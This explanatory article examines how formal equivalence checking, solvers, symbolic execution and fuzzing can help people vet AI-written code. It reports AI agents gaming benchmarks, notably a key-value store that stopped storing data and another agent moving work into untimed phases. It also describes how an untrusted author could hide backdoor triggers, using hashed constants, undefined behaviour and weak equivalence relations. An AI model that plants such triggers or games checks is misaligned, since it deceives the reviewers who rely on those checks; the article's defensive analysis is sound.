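# Can formal equivalence checking help humans oversee AI-written code?

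## What an equivalence check can say about untrusted code

Formal equivalence checking methods compare two programs or two circuit designs and try either to prove that they behave alike on every input or to find an input on which they differ. Chip designers have relied on such checks for decades. AI agents now write code faster than people can read it, and researchers have begun to apply the same checks to that code. These checks compare a candidate program, the AI-written code that somebody has to accept or reject, with a reference program, which is either a trusted program or an older version of the same code.

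The reviewer worries about hidden behavior, meaning anything the candidate does that its user did not ask for and would not notice in ordinary use. A trigger is the input or condition that causes the behavior.

### Untrusted authors

Treating a code-writing model as untrusted means accepting its code only on evidence that does not depend on the model, whether or not the model is believed to be hostile. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a set of verification tools written entirely by AI agents, and assumes that any of those agents may be wrong or may game its objective. A gaming agent might weaken a specification (a precise, machine-readable statement of what a program must do) until it is trivial, edit the tests, or report a success that no check supports. Philipp does not assume targeted malice, but the design has to hold even if an agent behaves like an adversary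 rewarded for every pass. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, also considers outside attackers. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he points out that someone who poisons a model's training data could slip subtle vulnerabilities into everything the model writes, and could study a test suite to plant bugs that evade it.

Whether a fault is accidental or deliberate matters much less for an equivalence check than for deciding what to do about the model that wrote the code. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (de Moura and Bjørner, 2011) describes a routine that searches a sorted array and finds the midpoint by adding two positions, `low` and `high`. If both equal 2^30, their sum is 2^31, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer, so it wraps around to −2^31 and the program reads outside the array. This is an ordinary programming mistake,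 but like a backdoor, it leaves the code right on nearly all inputs and wrong on a narrow set that everyday testing never reaches. A checker works from the program text alone, so it computes the same failing input whatever the author intended. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), which describes an AI pipeline that produces proofs for a separate program to check, similarly argues that the check catches errors in proofs "whether accidental or deliberate."

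A deliberately planted bug can be harder to detect than an accidental one, because an author who knows which checker the reviewer will run can choose a trigger that is hard for that checker to find.

### One question and three verdicts

The check is a search. It looks for an input x with

reference(x) ≠ candidate(x)

and if no such x exists, the programs agree. *PrediPrune* (2025), a study of a tool that replaces fragments of code with cheaper ones, has about the smallest possible example. The original fragment computes `x * 2` and the proposed replacement computes `x << 1`, which shifts the binary digits of x one place to the left. The tool searches for an integer x on which the two results differ. There is none, so the replacement is safe.

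The search covers only inputs in scope. In *SkillForge* (2026), a system in which language models write programs in the verification language Dafny, the check first confirms that the two programs have the same input and output types. It then confirms that their preconditions (what each requires of its input) and postconditions (what each guarantees about its output) are logically equivalent. If both steps succeed, it compares the programs' results on every input that satisfies the shared precondition. One example multiplies x by ten and requires x to be at least 0. The proof doesn't cover what either program does with −1, so the check would miss a trigger placed there. Whoever sets up a check must also decide whether to compare only the returned value or also files written, messages sent and time taken.

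An equivalence check can prove the programs equal, find a counterexample (a concrete input on which they differ), or end undecided because it ran out of time or encountered something it could not analyze. Only a proof of equality justifies accepting the code based on the check. A difference may be harmless, or may be the change the user requested, but a person has to read it to find out.

If a reviewer treats an undecided result as a pass because the tool found nothing wrong, an untrusted author can easily get code accepted by writing it so that the checker cannot finish. Researchers who need a strict measure already refuse to count undecided results. In *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025), language models wrote small programs that test whether a string meets a set of requirements. The experiment counted a program as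 formally correct only when a solver had proved it equivalent to a known-good version, and disregarded every timeout and "unknown". An undecided result is not evidence of wrongdoing either. Philipp attaches no claim to the verdict "not certified", because a sound checker may still reject correct work. Under this strict rule, some good code has to wait for a human or be rewritten.

### A fee function with one altered account

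Suppose a payment system charges a fee of one percent. Amounts are whole numbers of cents, division rounds down, and account numbers are 64-bit integers. A model rewrites the function and adds a line:

```
reference(account, amount):
    return amount / 100

candidate(account, amount):
    if account == 7305918264410937526:
        return 0
    return amount / 100
```

There are 2^64 possible account numbers, about 1.8 × 10^19. A billion tests with uniformly random account numbers have about a 5 in 100 billion chance (10^9 / 2^64) of hitting the altered one. Trying every account number at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

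An SMT solver, by contrast, decides whether any choice of values makes a logical formula about numbers, arrays and similar data true. Here the formula states that the two fees differ, and it splits into two cases. Either the account is the special one and 0 ≠ amount / 100, or it is some other account and amount / 100 ≠ amount / 100. As de Moura and Bjørner explain, most SMT solvers split this work between two components. A SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, picks a case, works out the consequences and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. A second component handles arithmetic and tests whether the chosen case is possible. If the SAT solver starts with the ordinary accounts, the arithmetic component finds the case impossible, because no number differs from itself, and the solver adds a clause to the formula that rules it out. An amount of 100 satisfies the remaining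 case, so the solver returns account 7305918264410937526 and amount 100, for which the reference charges one cent and the candidate charges nothing.

The solver finds the number in a tiny fraction of a second because it is written in the code. A human reader would also spot it in a function of three lines, though perhaps not in one of three thousand. Godefroid (2020) gives a similar example in *Fuzzing*, a program that crashes if its 32-bit input plus 3 equals 13. One random test has a 1 in 2^32 chance of crashing it, but a solver returns the crashing input, 10.

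Uniformly random testing is a weak method, though, and not a fair measure of testing in general. Coverage-guided fuzzers generate inputs, keep those that reach new parts of the code, and vary them further. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) shows that a plain fuzzer of this type also stalls on a 64-bit comparison. In its example, a check for a fixed eight-byte header, an input with seven correct bytes reaches no more code than an input with none. Some tools get around this by splitting the comparison into eight one-byte comparisons, each with only 256 possible values. The REDQUEEN fuzzer instead records both sides of each comparison while the program runs and copies the expected value into the next input. AFL++, an open-source fuzzer, includes this method and would very likely find the altered account quickly.

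The candidate's author could respond by making the code compare a cryptographic hash of the account number (a scrambled value that is very hard to reverse) with a stored constant. The account number would then appear nowhere in the code. The fuzzer would probably find nothing, and the solver would probably run out of time. With a clean fuzzing log, the reviewer may well accept the code. A solver timeout counts as undecided, so under the strict rule the code would not be accepted.

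### Proofs that anyone may write

A reviewer can confirm one of a solver's two definite answers more easily than the other. If the solver finds a counterexample, the reviewer can run both programs on it and see them behave differently. If it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, Philipp observes that the reviewer has nothing to inspect. The reviewer has to trust a large program, and Philipp found soundness defects in five solvers, including the widely used z3.

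The remedy is to make the solver write down its reasoning as a certificate, which a much smaller program can check. Philipp illustrates one format with four statements about two true-or-false variables: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y". No assignment makes all four true, and the certificate shows this in two steps. The first step derives "x" from statements 1 and 2, because if x were false, statement 1 would force y to be true and statement 2 would then fail. The second step derives a contradiction from "x" and statements 3 and 4, because statement 3 now forces y to be true and statement 4 then fails. Finding these steps in a real problem can take a long search, but the checker doesn't have to search because each step lists the statements it relies on.

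Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq apply the same division to mathematical reasoning in general, including arguments about loops and data structures of any size. A person or an AI writes a proof, and a small component called the kernel checks every step. The pipeline in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* treats Lean's proof-search machinery and library as untrusted because they run to millions of lines, any of which may contain a bug. De Moura says a suitable kernel takes a few thousand lines, which is small enough to audit completely, and that the AI and all the automation can remain untrusted. The Lean project (2026) also lists several independent kernels for Lean, written in Rust and in Lean itself. A false proof that exploits a bug in one of them would have to get past the others.

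Nobody therefore needs to know who wrote a proof or why. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes an extreme case. For five weeks, Hickey directed five AI agents that wrote a compiler, a small operating layer and a processor design, and no human reviewed any of the proofs. The Lean kernel accepted or rejected each one, while Hickey focused on the statements that the agents were proving. He is a specialist in formal methods and calls the project an existence proof, so it is weak evidence about what an ordinary team could do. His log also records many errors that a kernel cannot catch, such as claims with the wrong scope.

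A proof establishes only what its theorem states. De Moura reports an experiment in which Claude, a general-purpose model, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original at every compression level. As first published, the theorem covered data smaller than one gibibyte. It relates the new compressor to the new decompressor and does not involve the original C code. The evidence that the Lean version behaves like the C library was that it passed the library's test suite. De Moura describes this as "confirming behavioral equivalence", but unlike a proof of equivalence, passing the tests confirms agreement only on the tested inputs.

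### Why no method settles every case

No procedure can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what a program computes, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Computing the same results as a given reference program is such a property.

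No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. Let P be any program. Suppose the reference takes a whole number x and always returns 0, while the candidate takes x, runs P for x steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. The two agree on every x exactly when P never stops. A procedure that could decide equivalence for every pair would therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

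The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove that two particular programs agree, and much everyday code is far from the hard cases. The fee function has no loops and its inputs have a fixed number of bits, so it translates into a formula of fixed size that a solver can always decide, given enough time. The practical obstacle is time, because the SAT problem is NP-complete and every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Yet de Moura and Bjørner reported in 2011 that solvers already handled formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. Godefroid reports that, in production use at Microsoft, a testing tool generated 130 million constraints from 300 Windows applications, and z3 solved about 99 percent of them in one second or less.

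That figure is encouraging, but it does not carry over directly to equivalence checking. Each constraint described a single path through one program, whereas an equivalence check has to cover all paths through two. The people who wrote those Windows applications were also not trying to make the solver fail. If a loop has no fixed limit on its repetitions, the checker needs an argument that covers any number of them, or it has to stop at some bound and leave longer runs unexamined.

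### Origins in chips and compilers

Equivalence checking became routine in chip design because many people and programs change a design before manufacture. Engineers describe the circuit in a hardware description language such as Verilog. Software turns the description into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections. Other tools then rewrite the netlist to save space or power, and engineers sometimes edit it by hand. Any of these steps can introduce an error. Designers once re-ran their simulations on the final netlist, but this was slow and could miss errors that the test cases didn't trigger. An equivalence check compares the netlist with the original description on all relevant inputs.

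Hickey used equivalence checks on the processor that his agents designed. The checks compared the Verilog with the files that the agents' tools had emitted, and the finished netlist with the Verilog, at points where the Lean kernel could not read the design. In the version first submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from designs that the kernel had checked, and the other 614 came from Verilog that agents had written directly. For those 614, a match between the netlist and the Verilog shows that the tools translated the agents' design faithfully, but not that the design was right.

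The closest precedent for checking AI-written code comes from compilers, which translate source code into a form that machines can run. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each run of a compiler instead of proving the compiler itself correct, because such a proof is very hard and has to be redone whenever the compiler is revised. An analyzer compares the source program with the compiler's output and produces either a proof script or a counterexample. A proof checker, simple enough to verify almost by inspection, then makes the final check of the script. The
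 check doesn't depend on how the compiler produced its output. Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the idea to the GNU C compiler, comparing the program before and after each pass without help from the optimizer. The lecture slides *Formal Verification of Compilers* state that if the check of a run does not succeed, the compiler stops, and its users have to hope that this seldom happens.

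This scheme suits coding models very well in that a reviewer can check each program a model writes. Nobody can prove in advance that a model will write only correct code, and its developers replace it every few months. The scheme suits coding models less well when there is no complete reference program. A compiler always starts from a source program that fixes what its output may do, but a coding model usually starts from a request in English, often to change how existing code behaves. There may then be no program that the candidate should match in full, and somebody has to decide which parts of the old behavior must stay the same.

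## Choosing the program to compare with and the behavior that must match

Before running any tool, a reviewer must choose a reference program and decide which parts of its behavior the candidate must reproduce. A poor choice of either can leave hidden behavior undetected, even if the checker makes no mistakes.

### The version already in use

When a model changes existing code, the obvious program to compare with is the original. The original already determines many small details that nobody wrote down, such as what happens when a file is empty or the same request arrives twice. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes this as a fundamental difference between optimizing a program and writing one from scratch, because an agent that starts from nothing has to infer those details. Comparing with the original can also expose rules that the model invented. For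 example, the paper describes one agent that deletes database entries older than thirty days and another that silently drops duplicate refund requests, although nobody asked for either.

The old version is already available, but it may have faults, and updates often add new ones. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking changes to C programs, cites a finding that between 14.8 and 24.4 percent of post-release fixes in major operating systems were incorrect.

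A program that passes an equivalence check keeps any flaw hidden in the reference. Suppose the old version of the fee function, used as the reference, already exempted account 7305918264410937526. A candidate that copies the exemption passes, and the proof is correct because the two programs agree. A rewrite without the exemption fails, with that account as the counterexample. A reviewer who assumes that the reference is right might then ask the model to put the exemption back.

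The choice of which version to compare with matters more once models write most versions. If a model wrote last month's release and somebody accepted it after a quick look, this month's check will rely on that release being correct. It is safer to compare with the last version that people had good reason to trust, even if it is several releases old, although reviewers will then have a longer list of intended differences to read.

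### Originals in another language and deliberately simple programs

When a model translates a program, the original is the natural one to compare the translation with. A common case is moving old C code to Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors. The C program is complete and has often been in use for years, but the two languages define behavior differently.

In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) get around this by compiling both programs to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that C and Rust compilers can both produce. The same data can still be laid out differently there. A list in C may be a bare pointer to its first element, while a list in Rust may be a record with a capacity, a pointer and a length. Their tool, R2C2, therefore relates both layouts to one abstract list and compares the lists. A reviewer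 who relies on the result has to trust the C program and also the descriptions of the library functions, which Kim and colleagues assume are faithful. The result extends to the C source and the finished binary only if the compilers are correct too.

A reviewer can also write the simplest program that does the job and use it as the reference. One of Kim and colleagues' examples is a function that checks whether a list of numbers contains a duplicate by copying the list, sorting the copy and looking for equal neighbors. A simpler program would compare every number with every other number. That takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million numbers, which is too slow for production, but the program is easy to understand and has no sorting step to get wrong. Although testers could run it only on short lists, a proof that the two programs agree doesn't require running it.

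But somebody has to write the simple program, and many programs have no simple version. If the model that wrote the candidate also writes the reference, both may reflect the same misunderstanding. Krentsel and colleagues similarly point out that AI reviewers working from the same incomplete requirements can all overlook the same omission.

### A parser that nobody read

A specification can also serve as the reference if a computer can run it. It may be very slow, but it can be far shorter than the code it describes, so a person can read all of it.

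VentureBeat reported a case from Theorem, a startup that builds tools for verifying AI-written software. A customer had a 1,500-page document describing a data format, and an old parser that leaked memory, crashed and handled only 10 megabits per second, when the customer needed 1 gigabit per second. The old parser would have made a poor reference, because a program that matched it exactly would also have crashed. Theorem instead used an executable specification of a few hundred lines in place of the document. Its system then generated 16,000 lines of parser code, and an "equivalence-checking harness" compared the parser with the specification. The customer put the parser into production without anyone reviewing the code by hand.

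This account comes from Jason Gross, one of Theorem's founders, as quoted in VentureBeat, which names neither the customer nor the format. An equivalence-checking harness may only run the parser and the specification on many inputs and compare the results, without proving that they always match. In that case, it could miss a trigger as rare as the exempt account number anywhere in the 16,000 lines.

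Even with a proof, people would still have to check that the few hundred lines of specification correctly capture the 1,500 pages. If the specification omits a rule, a parser that breaks that rule can still match the specification. Gross says the customer can be confident that "no information is lost during parsing", but this claim is only about the parser's output, so it could be true even if the parser also sent a copy of every file to a stranger.

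The approach is still attractive because a careful person can read a few hundred lines in a day, but not 16,000. However, someone has to produce a specification for each job unless one generator can supply them for a whole class of tasks, as in Theorem's *lf-lean*.

### Four definitions of agreement

After choosing a reference program, the reviewer has to define what it means for the candidate to agree with it. Let R(x) be the set of outcomes the reference can finish with on input x, and let C(x) be the corresponding set for the candidate. We use sets because some programs can finish in more than one way on the same input, for example when the result depends on which of two threads runs first. If a program never finishes on x, its set is empty (∅).

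The input x has to include everything the program can read. Charalambous and colleagues count the replies of outside services as part of x, so that both versions receive the same replies. x should also include the clock, because a check that fixes the date at today would miss a candidate that starts to misbehave next January.

**Full equivalence** requires, for every x in scope,

R(x) = C(x)

Both programs must finish on the same inputs with the same outcomes, including any wrong ones. This requirement allows differences only in things the reviewer chose not to compare. It suits a refactoring, where behavior is not supposed to change, but it rejects every bug fix. Charalambous and colleagues observe that weaker relations are easier to prove, which is one reason tools often check one of those instead.

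**Partial equivalence**, in its weaker form, requires agreement only where both programs finish:

if R(x) ≠ ∅ and C(x) ≠ ∅, then R(x) = C(x)

A candidate passes even if it loops forever for one account number, because C(x) is empty for that account. In a payment system, an outsider could use such a loop to stop the service.

Charalambous and colleagues use the same name for a stricter formula, "if R(x) ≠ ∅, then R(x) = C(x)". This formula rejects a new infinite loop, since an empty C(x) cannot equal a non-empty R(x). The candidate may behave in any way only on inputs where the reference never finishes. However, the theorem behind their tool assumes that both versions finish, so a pass does not rule out a new infinite loop, and they leave detecting such loops to future work. A reviewer therefore needs to know a tool's assumptions as well as the name of the relation it checks.

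An untrusted author could also exploit the weaker form in two steps. The author first submits a version of the fee function that loops forever on the special account, and it passes the check against the original. The author then submits a second version that returns a fee of 0 for that account and is otherwise unchanged. If the reviewer compares this version with the looping one, it also passes, because the looping version returns no fee for that account to compare. Comparing the second version with the original would expose the change.

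**Conditional equivalence** allows for bug fixes. The reviewer states a property φ that marks the behavior worth keeping, and the check requires

if R(x) satisfies φ, then R(x) = C(x)

Suppose refunds reach the fee function as negative amounts, and the old version charges a negative fee on them, so it pays the customer extra. With "the fee is not negative" as φ, the candidate must match the old version on all ordinary payments and may do anything on refunds. The developer wants a fee of 0 on refunds, but a candidate that keeps the entire refund as a fee also passes, and so does one that does this for only one account. The reviewer has to constrain the repaired inputs separately, for instance with a contract for the function.

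Some fixes change the outcome on every input. In an example from Charalambous and colleagues, the function `shrink` should trim a box by 2 in both width and height, but the old version trims only the width. If φ were "the height is right", the old version would never satisfy it, and the check would accept any candidate. Charalambous and colleagues instead compare only what the function's caller can observe. The only caller in the example, `usable_width`, reads just the width. Both versions subtract 2 from the width, so the fix passes. A candidate that set the height incorrectly would also pass, which would matter once someone wrote a caller that reads the height.

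**Refinement** works in one direction only:

C(x) ⊆ R(x)

A candidate refines a reference if the reference could also have produced every outcome the candidate can produce. For example, if a reference may return search results in any order, a candidate that always returns them alphabetically is a refinement, and most people would be happy with it. A usable definition must also count running forever as an outcome. Otherwise, a candidate that never finishes would have an empty set of outcomes and would qualify trivially, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

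The same freedom can be dangerous when the reference is meant to be random. Suppose the reference can return any 128-bit encryption key. A candidate that always returns the same key refines it, since the reference could have returned that key too, but whoever wrote the candidate can read every message encrypted with it. Full equivalence would reject the constant key but still allow a generator that can produce every key and nearly always picks the same one, because it compares only which outcomes are possible, not how often they occur.

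### Where the C original is undefined

Refinement is the usual relation for translations from C because the C standard places no requirements on certain operations, such as reading outside an array or overflowing a signed integer. Kim and colleagues describe a program's behavior as a set of traces, each listing the program's exchanges with the outside world and its final result. When a program performs an undefined operation, their definition gives it every possible trace. Any behavior of the Rust program is then among those of the C program, so the translation passes.

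Compilers need this freedom, and so do honest translators, who cannot reproduce behavior that C does not define. But an untrusted author can use it to hide a trigger for malicious behavior. For example, the overflow in the earlier array search is undefined in C. A Rust translation that deleted the user's files whenever the sum of the two positions overflowed, but searched correctly in all other cases, would still refine the C original.

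Reviewers can avoid this problem by first proving that the C program performs no undefined operation on any input in scope. If the proof fails, they at least learn which inputs to examine in the translation. They need to check the scope just as carefully. Users of R2C2 can state which inputs the function is meant to handle. For any other input, the tool returns "none" for both functions without running either, so those inputs always count as matching.

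R2C2 sometimes rejects a translation that is correct with respect to the C source. A C compiler may replace an undefined operation with a specific behavior, and R2C2 then compares the translation with that behavior. These false alarms take up the reviewer's time but do not let bad code through.

### What counts as an outcome

The four formulas compare outcomes, and the reviewer has to decide what an outcome includes. In R2C2, a small driver around each function defines this. The driver receives an input, such as a list of numbers, and lays it out in memory as C or Rust requires. It runs the function, then reads back the return value and any data that the function received through a pointer. All of this goes into the trace, along with each exchange with the outside world. The trace leaves out scratch memory that the caller never reads and the time that the function takes.

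Exceptions and error messages are easy to overlook. Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, had a coding agent write a server compatible with the database Redis. The server compiled and passed its tests, but its error messages differed from those of Redis. Some client programs read the text of an error to decide what to do next, so the difference can change what they do.

Memory use can also matter, even when both versions return the same values. Charalambous and colleagues count a new memory leak or out-of-bounds array access as a regression because they compare the versions on runs where the old one was safe.

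A hostile author would do the most harm through files and network traffic. If the check compares only return values, a fee function that returns the right fee but also sends each account number to an outside server is equivalent to the original. If the trace includes network messages, the extra message makes the two programs differ on the first input. This works only if the checker's description of each library function includes the function's effects. If the checker treats a logging function as doing nothing, the candidate can leak data through the log undetected.

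The comparison usually has to exclude timing, since an optimization is supposed to change it. A program can therefore pass the check and still reveal a secret key through how long it takes to use the key. Krentsel and colleagues illustrate how narrow a functional check is with a very simple circuit, an adder for 8-bit numbers. The adder computes (x + y) mod 256, and a check can cover all 65,536 pairs of inputs. That check is complete for the adder's function but doesn't cover timing or power consumption, which need their own requirements.

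Sometimes it is better to check a property of the program than to compare its output directly. Ben Lorica, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (2026) how agents repeatedly optimized the Lean compression library that de Moura reported on. After each change, Lean rechecked the proof that decompression restores the original data. A check that required identical compressed files would have rejected any change that made those files smaller. The property that Lean checked allows such changes, but a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, so benchmarks are needed to catch that. In one benchmark, the library compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation.

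For a database, the outcome should also include whether data survive a crash. PostgreSQL's manual lists settings that make the database much faster for sites that don't need this guaranteed. One of them turns off fsync, the operation that forces data onto the disk, and an abrupt operating system crash can then destroy data. The fast and safe configurations give the same answers as long as nothing crashes. An agent told to improve speed could also give up crash protection without telling anyone, and a comparison would expose the change only if the inputs included crashes and restarts.

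A reviewer can instead state durability as a rule about the code. Turso, which makes a database, gives an example in *The final boss of reliability*: after the program writes a page of data, it must eventually call fsync. Turso notes that ordinary test runs may miss a violation, because most runs end up calling fsync for some unrelated reason.

### The database that stopped storing its data

A widely told story about a coding agent shows how much these choices matter. In the short version that Lorica gave on November 10, 2026, an agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing data, and it passed the tests. A week earlier, in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) had credited the story to a conference talk by Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist. Stoica also co-wrote *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, which retells the case and cites the original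 report from May 2026.

That report comes from *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). In their pipeline, Jitskit, AI agents build a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. The agents wrote the store from scratch, rather than speeding up an existing database as some retellings suggest, and then revised it repeatedly to raise its score on a standard benchmark. After about twelve rounds without progress, the reported speed jumped about sixfold. The jump surprised a human reviewer, who inspected the code and found a random number generator in the part that handles reads.

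The benchmark computed each test value from the key and a small seed. The agent had worked this out, so its store kept only a 16-byte seed per key and recomputed the value on each request. The answers were right and passed the correctness checks. In the paper's main workload, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 GB, while their seeds take up 4 GB. The store was fast because the whole dataset now fitted in memory.

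An equivalence check would have caught this without mentioning disks or crashes. The reference program could have been a dictionary, a few lines long, that returns the last value saved under a key. There are 2^800 possible values of 100 bytes and only 2^128 possible seeds, so nearly all values must come back wrong. Any one of them is a counterexample that shows up in the return value. The tests missed the problem because they used only values that the generator could reproduce.

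A store with a different fault might keep every value in memory and never write to disk. It would match the dictionary on every sequence of reads and writes but lose everything in a power failure. Liu and colleagues recommend guarding against both faults by using test values that contain hidden randomness and tests that restart the store or run it low on memory.

Krentsel and colleagues find two gaps in the original setup. Nobody had written down that the store must preserve arbitrary values, and the benchmark tested it with predictable ones. The predictable values look like the more serious fault, because an example specification in Liu and colleagues' paper already requires a read to return the last value written. A check that applied this rule to all possible values would reject the store.

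Liu and colleagues audited the finished designs for production use and found less obvious faults. One design discarded new data once a search through its index passed 64 slots, which a code comment described as "extremely rare". Another silently overwrote old keys when a buffer filled up. The benchmark ran for 30 seconds and never reached these limits. For a program that keeps data between requests, the input x is a sequence of requests, and a comparison restricted to short sequences would have missed both faults.

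Even a measured speed depends on what the reviewer chooses to observe. Liu and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, on the same tasks without their safeguards. In one run, the agent postponed part of its work on the index to the validation phase, which the benchmark did not time.

### Matching the task to a reference and a relation

The pairings below are a reasonable starting point. In each row, the outcome should include exceptions, files and network traffic, unless the reviewer has a specific reason to leave one out.

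| Task | Reference | Relation | What still needs a separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Last version that people had good reason to trust | Full equivalence | Faults already in the old version; timing |
| Translation | Original program in the old language | Refinement | Inputs on which the original is undefined; values that must stay random |
| Optimization | Trusted old version, or a simple program or executable specification if the old version is faulty | Full equivalence on results; refinement if the reference allows several answers | Speed and memory use; leaks through timing; survival of data after a crash |
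| Bug fix | Version with the bug | Conditional equivalence, with φ excluding the faulty behavior | Behavior on the repaired inputs |
| New feature | Version without the feature | Conditional equivalence on requests that do not use the feature | The feature itself, which has no reference |

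## Searching for a difference with fuzzers, symbolic execution and solvers

Once the reviewer has a reference program and a definition of agreement, a tool can look for a difference between the reference and the AI-written program. The tools that need the least computation run both programs and compare the results. Others use more computation to analyze many inputs at once, and some can prove that there is no difference.

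### Running both programs on thousands of inputs

Differential fuzzing generates inputs, runs both programs on each one and compares the outputs. Nobody has to write down the expected outputs, because the reference program produces them.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used this method to measure how often language models change what a program does when asked only to simplify it or make it faster. They gave six models 364 Python programs from three collections of programming exercises and asked for each kind of rewrite separately, which produced 4,368 refactorings. The prompts told the models to return the code unchanged if they could not rewrite it safely.

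A fuzzer needs inputs that the program is meant to accept to check a refactoring. In earlier work on the same exercises, GPT-4 had inferred the rules for valid inputs and people had checked them. The fuzzer then generated 2,000 inputs for a single function or 1,000 for a whole program. A refactoring counted as not equivalent if there was even one mismatch.

Dristi and Dwyer discarded refactorings that did not compile or ran out of time, which left 3,538. Of these, 933 (26 percent) were not equivalent to the original. The share ranged from 19 percent for GPT-4o to 35 percent for Codestral, and simplifying code was about as likely to change its behavior as optimizing it. The existing tests missed 202 of the 933. One collection with 21 tests per exercise and another with 3 both missed a little over a fifth of the faulty refactorings, so having more tests did not help much.

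The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these rates cover only the 3,538 of 4,368 refactorings that survived the filter. Most of the models were also old by February 2026. CodeLlama dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and current models probably make fewer mistakes on short exercises.

The differences were accidental, and Dristi and Dwyer could count only those that showed up in a few thousand inputs. If a difference affects one input in 2,000, 2,000 independent random tests miss it with probability (1 − 1/2000)^2000, or about 37 percent. A planted trigger can affect a far smaller share of inputs. Dristi and Dwyer do not report running times, but they sampled only 100 exercises from each of the two larger collections because so many runs would have taken too much computation.

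Fuzzers such as AFL++, which copy expected values out of comparisons, do better against planted triggers that are not hidden behind a hash. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 17 backdoors, seven authentic and ten made for the experiment. Its tool has no reference program and instead compares the requests that a program makes to the operating system on similar inputs. Two wrong passwords should lead to much the same requests, so a wrong password that opens a command shell stands out. The tool found all 17 backdoors, in an hour and a half on average, and left a person about seven suspicious behaviors to examine. A trusted reference would remove the need to guess which inputs should behave alike.

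### Turning paths into one formula

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. When it reaches a branch, it follows both sides and records the condition for each. At the end of every path, it has a formula for the result and a path condition, which describes the inputs that take that path.

Suppose a company adds a charge of 500 cents to bills more than 30 days late, and a model rewrites the function:

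```
reference(amount, days):
    if days > 30:
        return amount + 500
    return amount

candidate(amount, days):
    if days >= 30:
        return amount + 500
    return amount
```

Each function has two paths, which gives four combinations:

| Reference path | Candidate path | Inputs that take both | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| days > 30 | days ≥ 30 | days > 30 | Both return amount + 500 |
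| days > 30 | days < 30 | None | |
| days ≤ 30 | days ≥ 30 | days = 30 | amount against amount + 500 |
| days ≤ 30 | days < 30 | days < 30 | Both return amount |

The checker doesn't have to go through the combinations one at a time. It can write r for the reference's result and c for the candidate's, and give an SMT solver a single query:

(days > 30 → r = amount + 500) ∧ (days ≤ 30 → r = amount)
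∧ (days ≥ 30 → c = amount + 500) ∧ (days < 30 → c = amount)
∧ r ≠ c

The solver finds days = 30 and an amount, such as 0, for which the reference returns 0 and the candidate returns 500. If the candidate had used the same condition as the reference, no values would satisfy the query, which would prove the functions equal.

The weakness of symbolic execution is the number of paths it may have to explore. Twenty independent branches in a row produce up to 2^20 paths, about a million, and each iteration of a loop can add more.

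### Programs inside the Linux kernel

Symbolic execution therefore works best on short programs that are certain to stop. eBPF programs suit it well. They run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where they filter network traffic or record which files people open. Linux loads an eBPF program only if it can confirm that the program will finish.

*HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates eBPF programs from C to Rust. Both versions compile to the same low-level instruction set. Heimdall executes both symbolically and uses the solver Z3 to check whether their return values, the events they report or the data they store can differ. The programs store data in tables that map keys to values. To compare these tables, Heimdall adds an arbitrary key k to the query, and Z3 checks whether looking up k could give different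 results after the two runs. This covers every key at once, so Heimdall doesn't need to compare the tables entry by entry.

Heimdall translated 109 of 115 programs and proved each translation equivalent to the original. For three more, it proved some entry points equivalent but ran out of time or memory on the others, and it reached no verdict on the last three. A successful translation took 17.7 minutes and cost about three dollars on average, including writing and repairs.

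Dasu and colleagues also had four coding agents translate 51 of the programs without this checker, until each agent considered its translation equivalent. All the translations compiled, and Linux accepted 71 to 96 percent of them, depending on the agent. But Heimdall could afterwards prove only 6 to 11 of each agent's 51 translations equivalent. Across all the experiments, 27 percent of the equivalence failures arose because the two versions kept the same data in different kinds of storage, which may or may not matter to a user. Even so, an agent's belief that its translation was equivalent was poor evidence that it was.

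Some counterexamples exposed bugs in the original C programs. The program `filetop` copied 4,096 bytes for every file name, even when the name was shorter, and so leaked adjacent kernel memory. Dasu and colleagues found nine such bugs, and the developers have fixed eight.

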